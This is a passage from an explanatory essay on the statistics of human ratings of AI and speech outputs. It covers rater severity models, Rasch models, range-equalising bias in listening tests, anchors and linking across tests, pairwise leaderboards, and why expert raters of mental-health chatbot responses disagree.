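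Standardising also assumes that all raters saw outputs of similar quality. If one rater gets only excellent summaries and another gets only poor ones, both sets average zero after the correction, and the real difference between them disappears. Testers can reduce this risk by giving each rater a large, random selection of outputs from every system. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues study how normalising scores, allocating translations to raters and changing the number of ratings per translation affect whether a repeated evaluation ranks the systems in the same order.

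### A bias and an inconsistency for each rater

Researchers who test video and audio quality often estimate the raters' habits and the outputs' scores together. *Systematic Analysis of Experiment Precision Measures and Methods for Experiments Comparison* (2022) describes a model published by Li and colleagues in 2020, which has three kinds of parameter. In simplified form,

$$r_{ij} = q_i + b_j + s_j\, z_{ij} ,$$

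where $q_i$ is the output's "true quality", $b_j$ is the rater's bias and $s_j$ is the rater's inconsistency. In this equation $z_{ij}$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best estimate of $q_i$ subtracts each rater's bias and then gives more weight to consistent raters. Someone with an inconsistency of 0.5 counts four times as much as someone with an inconsistency of 1, because the weight is $1/s_j^2$.

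The model estimates each rater's bias by comparing their ratings with those of the other raters, so it can't detect a bias that they all share. If the whole crowd is half a point too generous, every rater looks unbiased and the scores stay half a point too high. *Systematic Analysis of Experiment Precision Measures* cites several studies in which crowdsourced ratings shifted towards higher scores.

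The model can also give too little weight to careful raters who hold a minority opinion. Suppose eight novices and two experts rate the two explanations as before. Each novice prefers A by 2 points and each expert prefers B by 1, so A leads by 1.4 points on average. The novices are 0.6 points from that average and the experts are 2.4 points from it, so on a first pass the experts look four times as inconsistent, and each gets a sixteenth of a novice's weight. A's lead then grows to 1.95, almost exactly the novices' opinion. The experts may have been perfectly consistent, but the model has no separate term for a steady disagreement about a particular output.

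### The many-facet Rasch model

Correcting for a rater's habits by adding or subtracting points doesn't work well at the ends of a scale. On a five-point scale, a generous rater who gives an output a 5 can't give it a 6. The many-facet Rasch model avoids this problem by modeling the odds that a rater picks one category rather than the one below it. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) traces the model to Linacre (1989) and calls it one of the most widely used for tests that rely on raters.

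Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2025), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply a version of it to AI outputs. Let $P_{icjk}$ be the probability that rater $j$ puts output $i$ in category $k$ on criterion $c$. Then

$$\log\left(\frac{P_{icjk}}{P_{icj(k-1)}}\right) = \theta_i - \delta_c - \rho_j - \tau_{jk} .$$

The left side is the log-odds of category $k$ rather than the one below it. The four terms on the right are:

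- $\theta_i$, the latent quality of the output
- $\delta_c$, the difficulty of the criterion, since it may be harder to score well on accuracy than on coherence
- $\rho_j$, the severity of the rater
- $\tau_{jk}$, the threshold that this rater sets between category $k-1$ and category $k$.

Suppose $\theta$ is 1 and both the difficulty and the threshold are 0. For a rater of average severity ($\rho = 0$), the log-odds are 1, so the higher category is about 2.7 times as likely as the lower one. A stricter rater ($\rho = 1$) is equally likely to choose either category. A lenient rater ($\rho = -1$) is about 7.4 times as likely to choose the higher category as the lower one.

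The thresholds describe how each person uses the scale. Someone who avoids extreme ratings has widely spaced thresholds, because they give a 1 only to very bad outputs and the top rating only to very good ones. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish measure this habit, called centrality, by the standard deviation of a rater's thresholds. (One sentence in their paper gives the opposite rule about spacing, but it contradicts this measure.) *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies a simpler version of the model to ratings of summaries, with one set of thresholds for all the raters in a group. This version estimates severity but has no term for an individual's centrality.

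The results are in log-odds units, which mean little to most readers. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026), a study of essays by language learners, converts them into a "fair average". This is the score the model predicts a rater of average severity would give on the original scale.

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) explains that analysts who use Rasch models traditionally treat poor fit as information about the raters, the questions or the construct, rather than adjusting the model until it fits the data. In the paper's study, nine language models rated social media comments for hate speech. On a question about violence, the models agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758. A tester who looked only at agreement would have missed that their thresholds were out of order, which meant that the five answers didn't work as five rising steps.

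According to *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, analysts using the model also typically assume that a rater is equally severe towards everything and that the order of rating makes no difference. A tired rater, or one who is harsh only about a certain kind of answer, breaks these assumptions. Researchers have developed extended models that relax some of them.

### Why raters must overlap

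If each system is rated by a different group of people, no model can separate the quality of the systems from the severity of their raters. Suppose two people rate only system X and give it an average of 4, while two others rate only system Y and give it an average of 3. X may be better by a point, or its raters may be more lenient by a point. Both explanations fit the data equally well because the Rasch equation contains only the difference $\theta_i - \rho_j$. Adding the same amount to the quality of all X's outputs and to the severity of all X's raters changes none of the predicted ratings.

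When two groups of raters judge two systems, the data can separate differences between the groups from differences between the systems only if some raters judge both systems or some outputs have raters from both groups. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend several raters per output, for example three to five, but warn that repeated ratings aren't enough if separate groups of raters never score the same outputs. A few shared ratings can connect two groups, but the comparison between them then depends entirely on those ratings.

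### The OpenAI summaries

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, who presented their work at a workshop in April 2026, tested the method on data that OpenAI had collected for a 2020 study. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 for coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The dataset has 6,312 ratings of summaries from 19 sources, each treated as a system. The sources include human writers and a method that copies the first three sentences of the article. The language models are now very old, but their age matters little for a test of how to correct ratings.

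Agreement between raters was modest, with quadratic weighted kappa ranging from .31 for coherence to .50 for factual accuracy. This measure is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, and it penalises each disagreement by the square of the distance between the ratings. The researchers attribute the modest agreement partly to the large number of 7s. When most ratings are the same, chance alone produces a lot of agreement, so kappa can be low even though raters often match. For factual accuracy, raters gave identical ratings 68.5% of the time.

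These figures come from the 371 summaries that at least two people rated. Many of the others had only one rater. If a kappa of .31 is roughly the reliability of a single rater, averaging five raters' scores would have raised the reliability to about .69.

The statistical model identified three raters as consistently lenient and three as mostly severe. One of the severe raters, Rater 10, also kept to the middle of the scale. The researchers then ranked the systems in three ways. On the raw means, a model called T5 came first among the AI systems, followed by a model trained on human-written news summaries and then one that OpenAI had trained with human feedback. Under a Rasch-type model that treats the ratings as categories but ignores who gave them, the human-feedback model rose to second. When the analysis also accounted for raters' severity and their tendency to keep to the middle of the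 scale, two human-feedback models ranked highest, ahead of T5 and the human writers. The weakest systems stayed near the bottom in all three rankings.

Part of the change therefore came from modelling the categories, not from correcting for raters. The researchers say the rest arose because the top system was scored by severe raters who avoided the ends of the scale, while lenient raters made some other systems look good. This explanation is less convincing than it sounds, because they also report that most raters scored all 19 summaries of any article they worked on, so a generally harsh rater would have lowered every system's score by a similar amount.

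The way they fitted the model suggests another explanation. They couldn't estimate one model covering all the systems, so they fitted a separate model for each. Suppose Rater 10 rates most systems normally but gives one of them low ratings. The separate model for that system treats the low ratings as severity and raises the system's estimated quality to compensate, although Rater 10 may have thought its summaries were worse. The same rater's estimated severity did vary between systems, and many of the centrality estimates rested on small samples. Comparing results across the separate models also requires a common zero point, and the paper doesn't describe setting one.

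The researchers did not check the adjusted ranking against any outside criterion. They could have set some raters aside and tested whether the adjusted scores predicted those raters' scores more accurately than the raw means did, or compared the accuracy scores with a count of factual errors. They say that the raw ranking "misrepresents" the systems, but without such a check the study shows only that the correction changes the order. Elsewhere they call the results a proof of concept, which is a fairer description.

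### When a harsh rater is right

All these corrections treat severity as something that shouldn't count. In the running example, the full correction for severity would raise every expert's rating by 0.75 and lower every novice's by the same amount. This makes the two groups' ratings comparable if the experts are just sparing with high marks. But if they have a higher standard because they know how a bad explanation can harm a learner, the correction removes some of that knowledge from the ratings.

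We can't tell from the ratings which is the case, because both kinds of rater produce the same $\rho_j$. Sachdeva and Boudol describe severity more neutrally, as a higher threshold for calling a comment hateful. By that description, a severe rater and a lenient one can both apply their standards correctly, and subtracting severity replaces both standards with one in between. That middle standard depends on who was on the panel, so recruiting more lenient raters would change the size of every correction.

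The problem matters less when all raters judge the same outputs and the testers only want a ranking, because subtracting each rater's severity then can't change the order. It matters most when different raters judge different systems, or when someone will compare the score with a pass mark. In those cases, testers can publish both the raw and adjusted scores and ask the severe raters for their reasons. If those raters point out faults that the others then recognise, the lenient ratings are the ones that need correcting.

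## Keeping the scale fixed across tests and over time

Corrections for severity compare each rater with the others in the same test, so they can't reveal that a whole panel was stricter than last year's. Suppose one synthetic voice scored 4.2 last year and another scores 4.2 in a separate test today. The matching scores show that the voices are equally good only if 4.2 stood for the same quality in both tests.

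The scale stays nearly fixed when testers change almost nothing. Camp, Kenter and colleagues (2023), in *MOS vs. AB*, repeated 113 of Google's listening tests within about a year, using the same questions, scales and clips. The averaged naturalness scores changed by a mean of 0.015 points (95% interval ±0.021), so there was no sign of a general drift.

Individual scores moved up or down by 0.068 on average. The usual formula for standard errors predicted 0.024 because it assumes all ratings are independent, even though each listener rates many clips. Clustering the ratings by listener raised the prediction to 0.069.

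Each of these averaged scores came from a test of a single system. When a test includes several systems, as many do, each system's score can depend on the others.

### How raters stretch the scale

Range-equalising bias is the tendency of raters to use the whole scale however good or bad the outputs are. If they did this completely, the worst output in every test would get a 1 and the best a 5, and a score would show only how an output compared with the others in the same test.

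Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, measured how far raters go in this direction. They started from an existing test in which 304 listeners had each heard one clip from each of 187 systems. These covered more than a decade of speech synthesis and voice conversion, and also included recordings of people. They then had new listeners rate the top 93, 46, 23 and 11 systems in separate tests. Five of the top 11 were natural speech.

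| Systems in the test | Largest drop from the original score | Significantly different pairs among the top 11 | Rank correlation with the original, top 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 187 (original) | – | 2 of 55 | – |
| 93 | 1.05 | 11 of 55 | 0.83 |
| 46 | 1.11 | 17 of 55 | 0.68 |
| 23 | 0.89 | 25 of 55 | 0.63 |
| 11 | 1.28 | 25 of 55 | 0.31 |

In the original test, no clip from the top 11 systems received a 1, but listeners who heard only those 11 gave many 1s. Scores fell most for the systems that ranked low in each new test, and the system that came last of the 11 fell by 1.28. The best systems' scores hardly changed, and a professional audiobook reader's score rose by 0.15. Because the change differs from system to system, no single correction can undo it.

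The stretching was only partial. Even in the smallest test, listeners chose high ratings much more often than low ones, although they had never heard the bad systems, so they must already have had some sense of absolute quality.

Two other explanations could account for part of the drops. The first is luck. Cooper and Yamagishi chose systems for their high original scores, some of which were probably high partly by chance. But each system had 304 original ratings, so if individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1, chance would typically add only 0.06 points. The second explanation, that the new tests used different listeners, is harder to rule out. However, the system that fell by 1.28 points when tested among 11 systems had fallen by only 0.89 when tested among 23. The researchers recruited listeners for both tests in the same way, so the further drop of 0.39 is good evidence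 that a system's score depends on the other systems in the test.

The scores of single clips moved even more. Pieper and Voran (2024), in *AlignNet*, report that one clip in this data scored from 1.8 to 4.5 across the five tests. Of the clips in one test, 41% moved by more than a point when listeners rated them in another. They write that the tests differed only in the range of systems, but the listeners also differed, and some clips had only four ratings. If each clip's ratings had a standard deviation of 1, chance alone would move about a tenth of clips by more than a point between a test with four ratings per clip and one with eight.

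### The same voice, years apart

Tacotron 2 is a well-known text-to-speech model. Its developers reported a score of 4.53 in 2018, and two other groups reported 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. Cooper and Yamagishi, who collected these figures, warn that comparing them directly is "not at all valid", because the tests had different listeners, sentences, training data, configurations and rating steps. The part of the system that produces the final sound also differed, so the three groups weren't testing the same voice. Cooper and Yamagishi offer the decline only as a possible case of range-equalising bias, in which an older model gets lower ratings because it is tested alongside better ones.

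*Back to the Future* (Le Maguer, King and Harte, 2022) reports a more controlled study, in which listeners rated systems from the 2013 Blizzard Challenge, a speech synthesis contest, alongside four modern ones. The old systems scored a full point lower than they had in 2013. According to Cooper and Yamagishi, the old systems kept their order, but a significant difference between two of them disappeared. *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric*, an announcement from ADAPT, the research centre involved, describes four later experiments in which the presence of either worse or better systems affected scores.

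The drop since 2013 could have come from the modern systems in the test or from listeners' experience of better voices in daily life. *MUSHRA-1S* (Lechler and Balić, 2025) cites the Blizzard study as evidence that listeners' expectations shift over time. But the Blizzard study changed both the date and the other systems in the test, so it can't separate the two causes. Separating them would require repeating an old test exactly, many years later. Camp and colleagues repeated tests exactly, but only within one year, because they didn't expect scores to fall in that time.

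Whether rising expectations are a problem depends on what the score is for. If the score is meant to summarise opinions, a voice that pleased people in 2013 but irritates them now should get a lower score. An engineer tracking technical progress on a fixed index would want to remove that drop.

All these experiments used speech. People who rate chatbot answers may also become more demanding as they use better chatbots, but the one-point drops are a poor guide to how much their ratings would change. Ratings of accuracy should shift less than ratings of style, at least when raters can spot the errors, because a false statement is false regardless of the other answers in the test.

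### References and anchors

One way to keep the scale fixed is to include outputs of known quality, called anchors, in every test. The ITU's MUSHRA method ("multiple stimuli with hidden reference and anchor") does this for audio. Listeners compare several versions of a clip and rate each from 0 to 100. They can also play the clean original, which is labelled as the reference. Testers hide an unlabelled copy of the original among the versions, along with one or more deliberately degraded anchors.

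Anchors don't stop the stretching. Cooper and Yamagishi describe a 2007 experiment in which Zielinski and colleagues kept the anchors the same, but scores still changed depending on whether the test had more high-quality or more low-quality samples. In *Rethinking MUSHRA* (2024), Varadhan, Gulati and colleagues saw little change when they added a strong new system to a test of Hindi speech. The VITS system scored 67.7 in the original test, and two copies of it scored 69.0 and 68.5 in the larger one. But the new system scored 73.7, well below the human reference's 84.2 in the original test, so it probably didn't extend the range of quality that listeners heard.

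An anchor must also sound bad in a way that listeners care about. In the original Hindi test, Varadhan and colleagues used human recordings with the high frequencies removed. This anchor scored 70.8, above all three synthetic voices, probably because its rhythm and intonation were still human. For Tamil, they instead used a synthetic voice with mispronunciations and skipped words, which scored 20.1. They conclude that low anchors seem to have no effect on the other scores and see merit in leaving anchors out. Their evidence is thin, because they tried each anchor in only one language.

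The labelled reference can also distort scores at the top of the scale. In blind comparisons, Tamil listeners slightly preferred the best synthetic voice to the human recordings. In the MUSHRA test, the same voice scored 71.4 and the human reference 85.2. Without the label, the voice scored 76.6 and the reference 78.7. Listeners who knew which clip was the reference may have marked down voices that differed from it, even those that sounded just as natural.

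Testers traditionally reject raters who score the hidden reference below a threshold more than 15% of the time. When Varadhan and colleagues raised the threshold, the synthetic voices' scores fell and the reference's score rose, but the ranking stayed the same. The rule removes raters who don't think the reference is excellent, so it partly creates the high score that is supposed to fix the top of the scale.

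Knowing that a clip is an anchor can affect its rating too. In *Expanding and Analyzing ODAQ* (2025), a study of an open dataset of audio ratings, one group rated muffled clips much lower when the clips served as anchors than when they appeared among other muffled clips. The study attributes this to the group's training, which had mentioned anchors.

MUSHRA is also hard to use with many systems. The ITU recommends at most 12 versions of a clip, and Lechler and Balić, who work at Cisco, find that five or six is best for online listeners. In their variant, MUSHRA-1S, listeners rate one system at a time against a fixed anchor and reference. For long-term tracking, they suggest adjusting the results so that the anchor and reference always have the same scores. If the anchor and reference score $a$ and $r$ in a new test, and their fixed values are $A$ and $R$, the simplest adjustment turns a system's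 score $x$ into

$$x' = A + (R - A)\,\frac{x - a}{r - a}.$$

In most of Lechler and Balić's tests of speech codecs, the adjusted MUSHRA-1S scores were within 3.4 points of those from an ordinary MUSHRA test. They agreed partly because the researchers had matched the two tests at the anchor and the reference. Using a better anchor lowered the codecs' scores and reversed the order of two codecs in MUSHRA-1S. One scored below the other with the low anchor, which a rerun confirmed, but above it with the better anchor. Lechler and Balić can't fully explain the reversal, and no straight-line adjustment could correct it.

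### The same raters every time

Testers can also use the same panel of trained raters for every test. The raters can then learn a shared meaning for each rating, and how harshly they rate doesn't affect comparisons between years as long as it stays constant.

But a listener who has spent three years searching for faults in synthetic speech will hear some that customers miss, so the panel may no longer represent the target population. Members also leave, and testers need to replace them a few at a time so that old and new members rate some of the same outputs.

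Training doesn't guarantee a shared scale either. Varadhan and colleagues gave their listeners several training sessions and five practice clips, but average ratings still varied widely from listener to listener. Even a panel with stable habits can spread its ratings differently across the scale when the outputs change.

### Linking two tests

Testers can measure shifts in the scale rather than try to prevent them. They include some outputs from the old test in the new one and compare the scores those outputs received each time.

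Telephone engineers used to keep the scale fixed with reference clips made by the modulated noise reference unit, a standard way of degrading speech by an adjustable amount. Pieper and Voran say the unit is no longer common, probably because its noise sounds very different from the faults of current systems. Any reference clip also takes up space in the test that could go to a clip from a new system.

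Suppose the outputs common to both tests averaged 3.8 in the old test, with a standard deviation of 0.6, and 3.2 in the new test, with a standard deviation of 0.8. These standard deviations describe how far apart the outputs' averaged scores are, not how much individual raters differ. A linear link matches both the averages and the spreads:

$$x_{\text{old}} = m_{\text{old}} + \frac{s_{\text{old}}}{s_{\text{new}}}\,(x_{\text{new}} - m_{\text{new}}).$$

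A new output that scores 3.6 is 0.4, or half a standard deviation, above the new average. Half a standard deviation in the old test is 0.3, so the linked score is $3.8 + 0.3 = 4.1$.

The same formula turns a perfect 5 in the new test into 5.15, which is impossible on the old scale. A curve can avoid this. Pieper and Voran suggest that order-preserving third-degree polynomials would usually be flexible enough.

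Noisy ratings can also distort the link. Suppose the common outputs had a true spread of 0.6 in both tests, but the new test had so few raters that each score had a standard error of 0.53. The new scores would then have a spread of 0.8, and the formula would shrink differences that the new raters hadn't exaggerated.

The most serious assumption is that one formula fits every output. In the running example, explanation B scores 3 in both the novice-heavy town and the expert-heavy one, so a tester who used B to link the towns would conclude that their scales agree. But explanation A's score differs by 1.8 points between the towns. Having more outputs rated in both towns would reveal the problem only if some of those outputs divided novices and experts as A does.

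Pieper and Voran built a system that can link tests with no outputs in common. One neural network gives each speech clip an intermediate score, and a much smaller network converts it to the scale of a particular test. The researchers choose one dataset as the reference, and the conversion leaves the intermediate scores for that dataset unchanged. Across nine datasets, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.77 with conventional training, 0.84 with a better training schedule, and 0.87 with both that schedule and the conversion. Raters judged naturalness in some datasets and quality or acceptability in others, so the conversion also has to account for differences in the question.

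*Progress and Challenges in DNN-based Objective Quality Assessment of Synthesized Speech* (Cooper, 2025) states that researchers cannot combine datasets from separate mean-opinion tests into a larger one. Pieper and Voran's results show that researchers can combine them to train a predictor if they also give it the source test of each score. These results don't show that the converted scores are right, because Pieper and Voran checked each prediction against ratings on its own test's scale.

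### Pairwise ratings and the missing zero

On public chatbot leaderboards, visitors typically see two anonymous answers and choose the better one. A statistical model then turns many such choices into a rating for each system. Visitors don't give numerical scores, so differences in how people use a scale don't affect the ratings.

Direct comparisons are also more repeatable. When Camp and colleagues repeated their tests, the correlation with the original results was 0.975 for preferences between pairs of systems and 0.835 for differences between their average scores.

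In a common version of the model, systems $i$ and $j$ have ratings $R_i$ and $R_j$, and the probability that a visitor prefers $i$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_i - R_j)/400}} .$$

A system rated 100 points above another is expected to win 64% of their comparisons. This prediction depends only on the difference between the two ratings, so adding 500 to every system's rating changes none of the predictions. The comparisons therefore can't determine where zero is, and the people who run the leaderboard have to choose it.

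One way to fix the scale is to set the average rating across systems to 1,000. Suppose three systems have ratings of 900, 1,000 and 1,100, and a new system arrives that is 300 points better than the best of them. To keep the average at 1,000, the ratings become 800, 900, 1,000 and 1,300. Each old system loses 100 points, although no rater has changed their mind about it.

The alternative is to fix one old system at 1,000. If visitors come to dislike its style, its rating stays the same and the systems that now beat it more often go up. Either way, the scale doesn't show which rating is good enough for use. Testers can find the lowest rating that is good enough by also asking whether answers are acceptable, but the standard for "acceptable" can drift just as the standard for a 4 can.

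### Crowding at the top

If raters never stretched the scale, improving systems would eventually all score close to 5. Cooper notes that speech tests are already saturating in this way. Lechler and Balić found that five-point ratings couldn't separate neighbouring codecs in a group of four good ones, while both versions of MUSHRA gave more detailed results. The near-ties between translation systems at WMT may be another case of saturation, or the systems may be about equally good.

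In Cooper and Yamagishi's data, removing the weaker systems raised the number of significantly different pairs among the top 11 from two in the wide test to 25. They advise researchers who want to separate similar systems to keep the range of quality narrow, but this makes the scores incomparable with those from wider tests. Testers who need both kinds of comparison can run a narrow test to choose between current systems and a separate linking test to follow progress over time.

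### The cost of a fixed scale

Suppose the linking test has 20 common outputs, and each output's average score has a standard error of 0.3 in both tests. With the standard deviation of 1 used earlier, that requires about 11 raters per output, or 220 extra ratings for each new test. Near the middle of the scale, the link in the worked example has a standard error of about 0.08. This adds an uncertainty of about ±0.16 to a linked score of 4.1, on top of the error in the new output's own score. The uncertainty is larger if the same few people rate all 20 outputs.

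These errors build up when testers link each year's test to the year before. After nine links, the standard error is about 0.25, so the uncertainty is about half a point either way. Linking every test directly to the first one avoids this, but people then have to keep rating outputs that sound more and more outdated. Those outputs also widen the range of quality in the test, which makes good new systems harder to tell apart.

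## What the average hides when raters disagree, and how to show it

Linking tests can make explanation A's score of 3.5 comparable from one year to the next, but the score doesn't show that five people gave A a 5 and five gave it a 2. A reader could equally assume that all ten were mildly pleased. Testers can publish figures that show the split, but what a reader should conclude from it depends on why the raters disagreed.

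### Three reasons for disagreement

Some raters click without reading. Others read carefully but understand the output or the question differently, perhaps because one pictures the reader as a beginner and another as a colleague. Raters who understand the output and the question the same way can still apply different standards. For example, one may think a factual mistake ruins a clear explanation, while another thinks it matters little.

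Ratings collected once give only weak clues about which of these happened. All five experts gave A a 2. Five people clicking at random would all choose the same rating only 1 time in 625, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. But the ratings don't show whether the experts misunderstood the question or had higher standards. Testers can find out more by rewriting the question, interviewing the raters and asking them to rate the same output again.

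| Reason | When the same person rates again | When testers clarify the question | Direction across outputs | Reasons given in interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | The rating changes unpredictably | Disagreement stays | No pattern | Vague, or unrelated to the output |
| Ambiguity | The rating may change | Disagreement shrinks | Follows each rater's reading of the question | Raters describe different questions or readers |
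| Different standards | The rating stays about the same | Disagreement stays | Consistent | Raters notice the same things but judge them differently |

No single test is decisive. A rater who misreads a scale will misread it the same way twice, and a rater who consistently differs from others in one direction could have a habit of giving low marks. Interviews can separate these cases, but people may invent reasons for ratings they gave without much thought.

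A statistical model can also assume the source of the disagreement. *A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments* (2020) contrasts two models of the same ratings. One attributes the random spread to the "ambiguity" of each output, and the other to the individual raters.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) combined ratings with interviews to find out why experts disagree. The researchers wrote messages from imaginary users, varying how serious the problem was and how directly the user described it. The topics included suicidal thoughts, hallucinations, eating disorders and ADHD. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each produced 90 responses.

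Three psychiatrists spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and practising together. Each then independently rated all 360 responses on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written them. Afterwards the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes.

The table's second column gives the intraclass correlation, which here measures a single rater's reliability and counts differences in raters' severity as error. The last column is the plain average of the three psychiatrists' means.

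| Factor | Intraclass correlation | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 3.16 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 4.33 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 3.95 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 3.59 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 3.96 |
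| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 3.81 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 3.73 |

The researchers use a guideline that classes anything below 0.40 as poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the pooled figure from 0.269 to 0.525, which the guideline classes as only fair. The largest gap between raters was on boundaries, which measures how clearly a response explains the limits of an AI system and when to seek professional help. Rater A's mean on that factor was 1.69 points above Rater C's.

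Jafari and colleagues measured disagreement about a response as the average distance of its three ratings from their mean. If two psychiatrists give a 4 and the third gives a 3, this distance is 0.44. It averaged 0.598 for responses about suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD. They report that suicide and self-harm divided the psychiatrists most, although their figure for responses that might reinforce hallucinations is slightly higher, at 0.602. But the six most disputed responses all concerned suicide or self-harm.

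In the interviews, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Expert A first asked whether a response could hurt someone and was fairly satisfied if it couldn't. Expert B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, so a safe but cold reply counted as a failure. Expert C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances. Because an AI system can't know these, C gave high marks for boundaries only when a response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. For A, it was enough that a response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

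Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects different clinical philosophies rather than measurement error. The interviews make this plausible for the boundaries ratings. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, and the explicit standard C described would produce that pattern.

But the scale probably contributed. Its description of a 2 begins with "No disclaimer" and mentions overstepping into diagnosis or treatment plans, while a 4 requires a clear statement of the AI's role and a recommendation of professional care when warranted. A response that recommends a doctor but has no disclaimer partly fits both. A and C may have resolved this ambiguity by their own standards, and a revised scale could have shown how much of the gap came from the wording.

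Expert B also pointed out that raters have to imagine the person receiving the response, and two raters may imagine different people. Giving all three psychiatrists the same description of the user would test whether this affects their ratings.

The harm ratings are harder to explain. The paper says that higher scores meant more harm, and that Rater C therefore considered the responses more harmful and less therapeutic than the other raters did. But on the printed scale, a 5 means no foreseeable harm, so of all the raters, C considered the responses least harmful. C's ratings could still be coherent, since a harmless response can be cold or lack a disclaimer, but they don't fit the paper's account.

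Some of the statistics also show less than the paper claims. Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203, which the researchers take to mean that one psychiatrist's high ratings went with low ratings from the others. But a steady difference in severity can also make alpha negative. If one person always gives a 4 and another always gives a 2, they disagree about every response, whereas two ratings drawn at random from the pool often match. Their agreement is then worse than chance, even though neither rates a response lower when the other rates it higher. The paper also notes that C gave a 2 to 96% of the responses that A rated 4, but C gave a 2 to 92% of all responses.

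Each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so the study can't show how consistent each one was. The researchers doubt more discussion would have helped, because the psychiatrists might have conformed to the group. That is a real risk, but discussion can also reveal that one person noticed a danger the others missed.

### Is the average a view that nobody holds?

Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging creates a compromise that matches no expert's judgement. This often happens, as with explanation A's 3.5, but it can happen even when raters nearly agree, as with ratings of 3, 4 and 4. The argument therefore matters only when the average falls in a wide gap between people's opinions.

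The table shows such a gap for boundaries, where the average of 3.16 is 0.38 below the nearest psychiatrist's mean and more than a point above C's. But the average is not always far from everyone. For five of the other seven factors, it is within 0.1 of one psychiatrist's mean. Even for empathy, where A and C are 1.25 points apart, it is close to B's. This doesn't show that B would accept every averaged score, because two people can have similar means and still disagree about individual responses.

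Three people also can't show how opinion is distributed among psychiatrists in general. If the researchers had asked 300, they might have found two camps, or that most were near 3 and A and C were unusual. The standard 95% interval for the mean of 3.82, 3.54 and 2.13 runs from about 0.9 to 5.4, wider than the whole scale. The study's own intervals are much narrower. They presumably describe how the results would vary with other responses, because resampling only three raters would produce much wider intervals.

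The study also had only one psychiatrist for each philosophy, so it can't separate the effect of the philosophy from the effect of the person. Another psychiatrist who emphasises culture might not insist on disclaimers. The researchers rightly call their result an existence proof and ask others to repeat it. One panel is enough to show that trained experts can disagree in a consistent direction after practising together, but not how often they do or whether a larger panel would also have nobody in the middle.

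### Differences between groups

Larger studies can compare many people from each group. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) recruited 1,095 people, about half in the United States and half in Germany. Each person rated five responses on five dimensions, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The messages all concerned gender. The researchers generated the responses with an old language model without safety filtering so that some would be offensive.

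The paper compares groups using a regression model for ordered categories that controls for country, gender, age, politics and ethnicity. It reports that men found the responses 18% less toxic than women did, but the 18% is a reduction in odds. If half the women agreed that a response was toxic, the model implies that about 45% of comparable men would. The table converts all the significant differences in the same way.

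| Group and comparison group | Dimension | Odds ratio | Agreement if the comparison group's is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | Toxicity | 0.82 | 45% |
| Men and women | Stereotypical bias | 0.79 | 44% |
| Conservatives and liberals | Emotional awareness | 1.27 | 56% |
| Conservatives and liberals | Sensitivity | 1.28 | 56% |
| Black and White participants | Emotional awareness | 1.44 | 59% |
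| Black and White participants | Sensitivity | 1.58 | 61% |
| Ages 51–60 and 18–30 | Helpfulness | 0.59 | 37% |

Germans and Americans didn't differ significantly on any dimension. The researchers made 70 group comparisons, so three or four would probably reach significance by chance even if no groups differed. Some of the seven results are strong enough that chance is unlikely to explain them. The age result is still puzzling, because people over 60 rated helpfulness much as the youngest group did. Only 46 participants were over 60, too few to show whether the effect stops at that age.

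Most of these differences are modest, and people within each group also disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was 0.38 among women, 0.38 among men, and between 0.33 and 0.44 in the political and ethnic groups the researchers checked. Publishing separate means for women and men would therefore still hide most of the disagreement. The running example is unusual because all its novices agree with each other, and so do all its experts.

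Groups can also rank systems differently. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain talk to two anonymous chatbots at once and choose between them. The study covered 28 models, which newer ones have since replaced. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. The French company Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain it came second and tenth in the same age groups.

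Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate, so chance alone would have moved some of them by a few places. Chance is unlikely to explain the larger effect of age, though, because the researchers collected similar numbers of comparisons from each group.

### How far ratings can spread

The simplest figure to report beside a mean is the standard deviation, which is 1.5 for explanation A and 0 for B. Readers also need to know how large it could have been, because the mean limits it. If a clip has a mean of 5, the top of the scale, the standard deviation must be 0 because everyone gave it a 5.

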